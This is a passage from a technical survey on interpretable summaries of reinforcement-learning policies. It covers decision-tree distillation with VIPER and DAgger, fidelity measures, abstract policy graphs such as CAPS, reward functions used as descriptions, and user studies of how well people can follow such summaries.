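3. Draw a training set from all the pairs, choosing each state s with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the agent's expected return from s.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

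After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

Steps 1 and 2 come from DAgger, and they teach the tree what to do after its own mistakes. Step 3 is new, and its weight is the largest loss in expected return that one wrong action could cause, so the tree uses its questions on states where errors do more harm. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. It also has the same weakness, because it relies on the agent's own estimates.

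The six-cell grid shows what running the tree adds. The agent starts in the top right, with weights of −1 for white cells and −5 for grey, and goes down, left, left and up. If the tree may ask only one question, about the row or the column, two trees get three of these four moves right:

- **Tree A:** in the top row go down, otherwise go left.
- **Tree B:** in the left column go up, otherwise go left.

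The weights do not distinguish tree A from tree B, because each tree's mistake is in a cell with a weight of 2. A robot that follows tree A bumps into the wall in the bottom left forever, while one that follows tree B crosses the grey cell and exits with a return of −6, against the agent's −4. Fitting a tree to the recording alone could produce either tree. If VIPER starts with tree A, a 20-step run adds 17 copies of the bottom-left cell to the data, all labelled "up", and the next round produces tree B. Allowing the tree a second question removes the remaining mistake on this route.

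Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for a general form of the method. The guarantee does not strictly cover VIPER, because fitting a decision tree does not meet the proof's conditions.

In tests on Pong, seven numbers replaced the screen image. The original neural network scored a perfect 21, as did a VIPER tree with 769 nodes. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a tree with three nodes was enough. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

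### Good scores and good copies

Bastani and colleagues do not report how often their trees agreed with the network, and they give an example of why agreement can be a poor target. An agent walks left along a row and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A copy that always goes left matches the agent everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, disagrees with the agent almost everywhere but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end.

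Later tests on Atari games found similar cases. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression agreed with its Ms Pac-Man agent 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed with its agent only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly better than the agent.

Outscoring the agent is good for a controller but not for a summary. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a tree that scored 233 in a moon-landing game where the agent it copied scored 149. The value difference is 84, the same as if the tree had scored 65. Someone who judged the agent by this tree would expect much better landings than the agent makes.

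A perfect score does not prove that the summary agrees with the original policy either. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in simulation. They used a program that checks logical formulas to test every starting position in the upper half of the screen. The program found one position near the edge from which the ball may get past the paddle because the paddle wavers. The original network did not have this fault. The check took less than five seconds, but such checks are usually very slow or impossible for large neural networks.

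The cost of each disagreement can be worked out exactly if someone can list all the states. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses an identity that can be written as

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = Σₛ m(s) · [Q̂(s, π\*(s)) − Q̂(s, π̂(s))]

Here J is the return of a policy, π\* is the agent's policy and π̂ is the surrogate's. m(s) is the number of the agent's visits to state s, with later visits weighted less, and Q̂ is the surrogate's Q-value. The bracket is zero wherever the two policies agree.

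In the six-cell corridor, a reconstruction that was wrong only in cell 4 had a value difference of 6.8, although the agent's Q-value gap there was only 1.9. The identity explains this by multiplying two quantities. The first is the agent's discounted visits to cell 4, which average 0.68 over the four starting cells. The second is the difference in what a robot following the surrogate earns from cell 4, which is 10 if it goes right just once and 0 if it goes left as usual. Multiplying 0.68 by 10 gives 6.8.

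The disagreement rate alone gives a much looser bound on the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the standard bound is 20,000 times the disagreement rate. The expected returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200, so the bound is only useful when the policies disagree in less than 1% of visits. In a task with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states, a bound based on the identity was typically about 13,700 times tighter.

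### What a smaller model costs

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* limits its trees to 1,024 leaves, so one decision takes about ten questions if the tree is balanced. The average scores before pruning were:

| Task | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
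| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees nearly match the agents in the three simplest tasks, but the HalfCheetah tree earns 44% less return than its agent. VIPER's tree for the same robot earns only 4% less than its agent, but it is almost five times as large and copies a much weaker agent.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found the same pattern in about 40,000 surrogates, which included trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. The surrogates almost always matched the agent in simple control tasks, but on average fell short in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Training on the agent's own trajectories gave worse results than DAgger, which supports the argument about compounding errors. The best type of surrogate varied by task, with trees tending to do best in the Atari games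 and small neural networks in the simple control tasks.

Part of the difficulty is geometric. If an agent goes left whenever one measurement exceeds another, the boundary between left and right is a slanted line on a graph of the two measurements. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that with B steps per measurement, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of rules for a slanted boundary grows at least as fast as B^(d−1), where d is the number of measurements. CartPole has four measurements, so halving the disagreement can take about eight times as many rules.

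A better vocabulary can shrink a summary more than pruning can. Garrido-Merchán also turned an agent's policy into a logic program whose rules refer to relations between objects, such as where the key is. Nine rules learned on an 8×8 grid earned average returns of 0.95 on 6×6 grids and 0.99 on 16×16 grids, while decision trees that used cell coordinates scored zero on both. In CartPole, which has no objects to refer to, the logic program did not beat an ordinary decision tree in any of 15 runs.

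Some researchers avoid the limits of copying by training a decision tree to maximise return directly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes that copied trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the agent well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and *SPOT* (2025) also argues for direct optimisation. Such a tree can replace the agent but does not summarise it, because its training does not favour the agent's action over another that earns as much return.

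### Graphs of abstract states

A tree gives the agent's next action but not what happens afterwards. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced *abstract policy graphs* to show both. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

The algorithm first groups states by the agent's action. It then looks for features that still make a difference within a group. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the importance is

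(v₀ − v₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states with and without the feature's 0, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm splits the group with the most important feature, ignoring the sign, and repeats until every importance is below a threshold.

In the six-cell grid, the agent goes left in the bottom right cell (value −3), the bottom middle cell (−2) and the grey cell (−5). The importance of being grey is 2.5 × √(2/3 × 1/3) = 1.18. Topin and Veloso set the threshold at the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action, which is 1 here. Since 1.18 exceeds this, the grey cell gets its own node. The other two cells share a node because the difference between them has an importance of only 0.5.

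The resulting graph has four nodes for five cells, and the merging makes it less accurate. After a move left from the merged node, the graph gives equal chances of staying in that node and reaching the bottom left. An agent in the bottom right will certainly go left twice, but the graph gives the second move left a probability of only 50%.

Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on an artificial manufacturing task in which some items require others. The graphs consistently predicted the agent's later actions when each action always had the same outcome, but when outcomes were partly random, accuracy fell steadily the further ahead they predicted. Each extra item doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, so the graphs stayed compact as the task grew from 32 states to over a billion.

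McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, made such graphs easier to read. Their method records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states into a hierarchy of clusters. It then picks the level of the hierarchy that minimises

value error + average entropy of actions + α × number of nodes

The first term is high if the graph's transitions do not fit the agent's value estimates, and the second is high if a node contains many different actions. The third adds a penalty of α for each extra node, which makes the trade-off between fidelity and size explicit. The software labels each node with phrases that the user supplies, such as "moving right slowly".

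McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of the agent's actions that the graph predicts, over about 2,000 steps per task. CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of graph in four of five tasks. In the fifth, a grid world, Topin and Veloso's graph was more faithful.

### Eight nodes against 534

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy. Its diagrams show which robots complete each task and which tasks must come before others. If robot 1 does task A, robot 2 does task B, and both then do task C together, the diagram has arrows from A and B to C but leaves the order of A and B open.

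For comparison, Boggess and colleagues adapted CAPS to draw a separate graph for each robot. In the largest version of Search and Rescue, with nine robots and seven tasks, the adapted CAPS graphs had 534 nodes and the new diagram had 8.

Much of this gap arises because the CAPS graphs cover 100 episodes, while each diagram covers only one. A diagram also has one node per task plus a starting node, so completing seven tasks always gives eight nodes, however complicated the behaviour. The 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, with 800 nodes in total. A diagram cannot predict a robot's action in a particular state, so it is closer to an outline of one trajectory than to a surrogate of the policy.

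The diagrams still helped people. Twenty participants answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task must come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the CAPS graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They also rated the new summaries as more complete, but did not rate them significantly better on any of six other scales.

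Participants saw the three most frequent plans as tables of robots and tasks, with the ordering rules in words, rather than as diagrams. The CAPS version showed each robot separately, so participants had to work out the cooperation themselves. The advantage may therefore come more from showing cooperation directly, or from the tables, than from the smaller number of nodes.

### A reward as the description

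A reward function can be even shorter. In the six-cell grid it consists of two weights, which could equally describe an agent in a grid of a million cells. However, they do not include any actions. To predict one, the reader has to find the action a that maximises

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The summary supplies only the reward R. The reader has to know the probability P that each action leads to each next state and the discount factor γ, and has to calculate V by planning.

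Even in this tiny grid, a reader has to plan five moves ahead to see that walking to the exit from the top right is better than standing still, because over four moves both incur a total penalty of 4. Wrong beliefs about the dynamics also lead to wrong predictions. A reader who thinks the robot can move diagonally will expect it to go from the top right to the bottom middle and then straight to the exit.

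A reward and a tree can also lead readers to different predictions when the world changes. Suppose a door now blocks the way from the bottom left to the exit, and the agent, which learned without the door, cannot detect it. A tree that copies the policy will correctly predict that the agent walks into the door. A reader who knows about the door and plans with the reward will wrongly expect the agent to cross the grey cell. Planning finds the best behaviour under the reward, but a trained policy may not adjust to the change.

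A recovered reward therefore has fidelity only in combination with a planner and a model of the dynamics. In Lage and colleagues' simulations, the matched IRL readers that reached 91% accuracy were programs that planned without error. The human participants never saw the recovered weights, so the study does not show whether a list of weights would have helped them predict the agent.

### Can a person follow the model?

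When the summary is a tree or graph, the extracted model itself reproduces the agent's behaviour, so its maker can run it alongside the agent and measure reconstruction accuracy and value difference directly. These measurements don't show whether a person can carry out the same steps.

Suppose a decision tree matches the agent in 95% of states and takes ten questions per decision. A reader who answers each question correctly 97% of the time reaches the correct leaf in 74% of cases, and so predicts the agent correctly about 70% of the time, ignoring mistakes that happen to lead to the right prediction. A smaller, less faithful tree that matches the agent in only 85% of states but takes three questions is a better summary for this reader, who would then predict the agent correctly about 78% of the time.

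Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following one decision and reading the whole model. The difference is large for deep trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with a maximum depth of 15 contain about 1,800 questions per agent. A reader can work out any one action by answering at most 15 questions, but would have to read far more to learn how the agent behaves in general.

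Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes for human tests: the time a computer takes to compute one action and the model's size in bytes. They first rewrote every surrogate as a plain sequence of steps so that software shortcuts would not distort the comparison. The results broadly agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. However, these measures don't reflect what the questions are about, so a question about an unfamiliar measurement takes no more bytes than one about a car's position.

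Tests on people have been less common. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that earlier work on a method for learning tree policies included no human experiments, and that Topin and Veloso evaluated their graphs only by computer. McCalmon and colleagues did test people, using the game Mountain Car, in which a car is too weak to drive straight up the hill on its right and must first gain speed by rolling back up the left slope.

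Participants saw a single moment from the game and picked the matching node in a graph. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked for the agent's next action. A control group had no graph.

| Graph | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier clustering method | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

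The paper's abstract gives success rates of 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest answers for each method. Over all answers, the rates are 70% and 16%.

People without a graph did far worse than random guessing among the three possible actions, probably because they expected the car to drive straight towards the flag. The CAPS graph corrected this expectation for most readers. It was also the only graph with labels in words, so the study does not show how much its clustering contributed. The 120 participants gave 163 answers, all about three moments the researchers picked from one episode.

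The 87% comes from participants who already knew the right node and only had to read off its action. Accuracy was much lower in Lage and colleagues' experiment, but participants there had to generalise to new states. Finding the node was harder than reading off its action, and most people could not do it without labels in words. Even a perfectly faithful graph is of little use to readers who cannot find the right node. Whoever makes the graph no longer has to predict how readers will generalise, but still has to describe states in terms they recognise.

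A language model could supply the descriptions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit a tree to the agent, then has a language model write explanations based on the tree. This adds a second source of error, since the text may misrepresent the tree, which may itself misrepresent the agent.

Another way to shorten a description is to start from what the reader already expects. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a contrastive explanation as one that describes the agent's policy relative to a policy the reader knows. Where the two policies agree, the explanation refers to the known one. For Mountain Car, it could start from "drive towards the flag" and list the exceptions. This would fail a reader who expected something else, so whoever writes the explanation would again need to know how the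 reader thinks.
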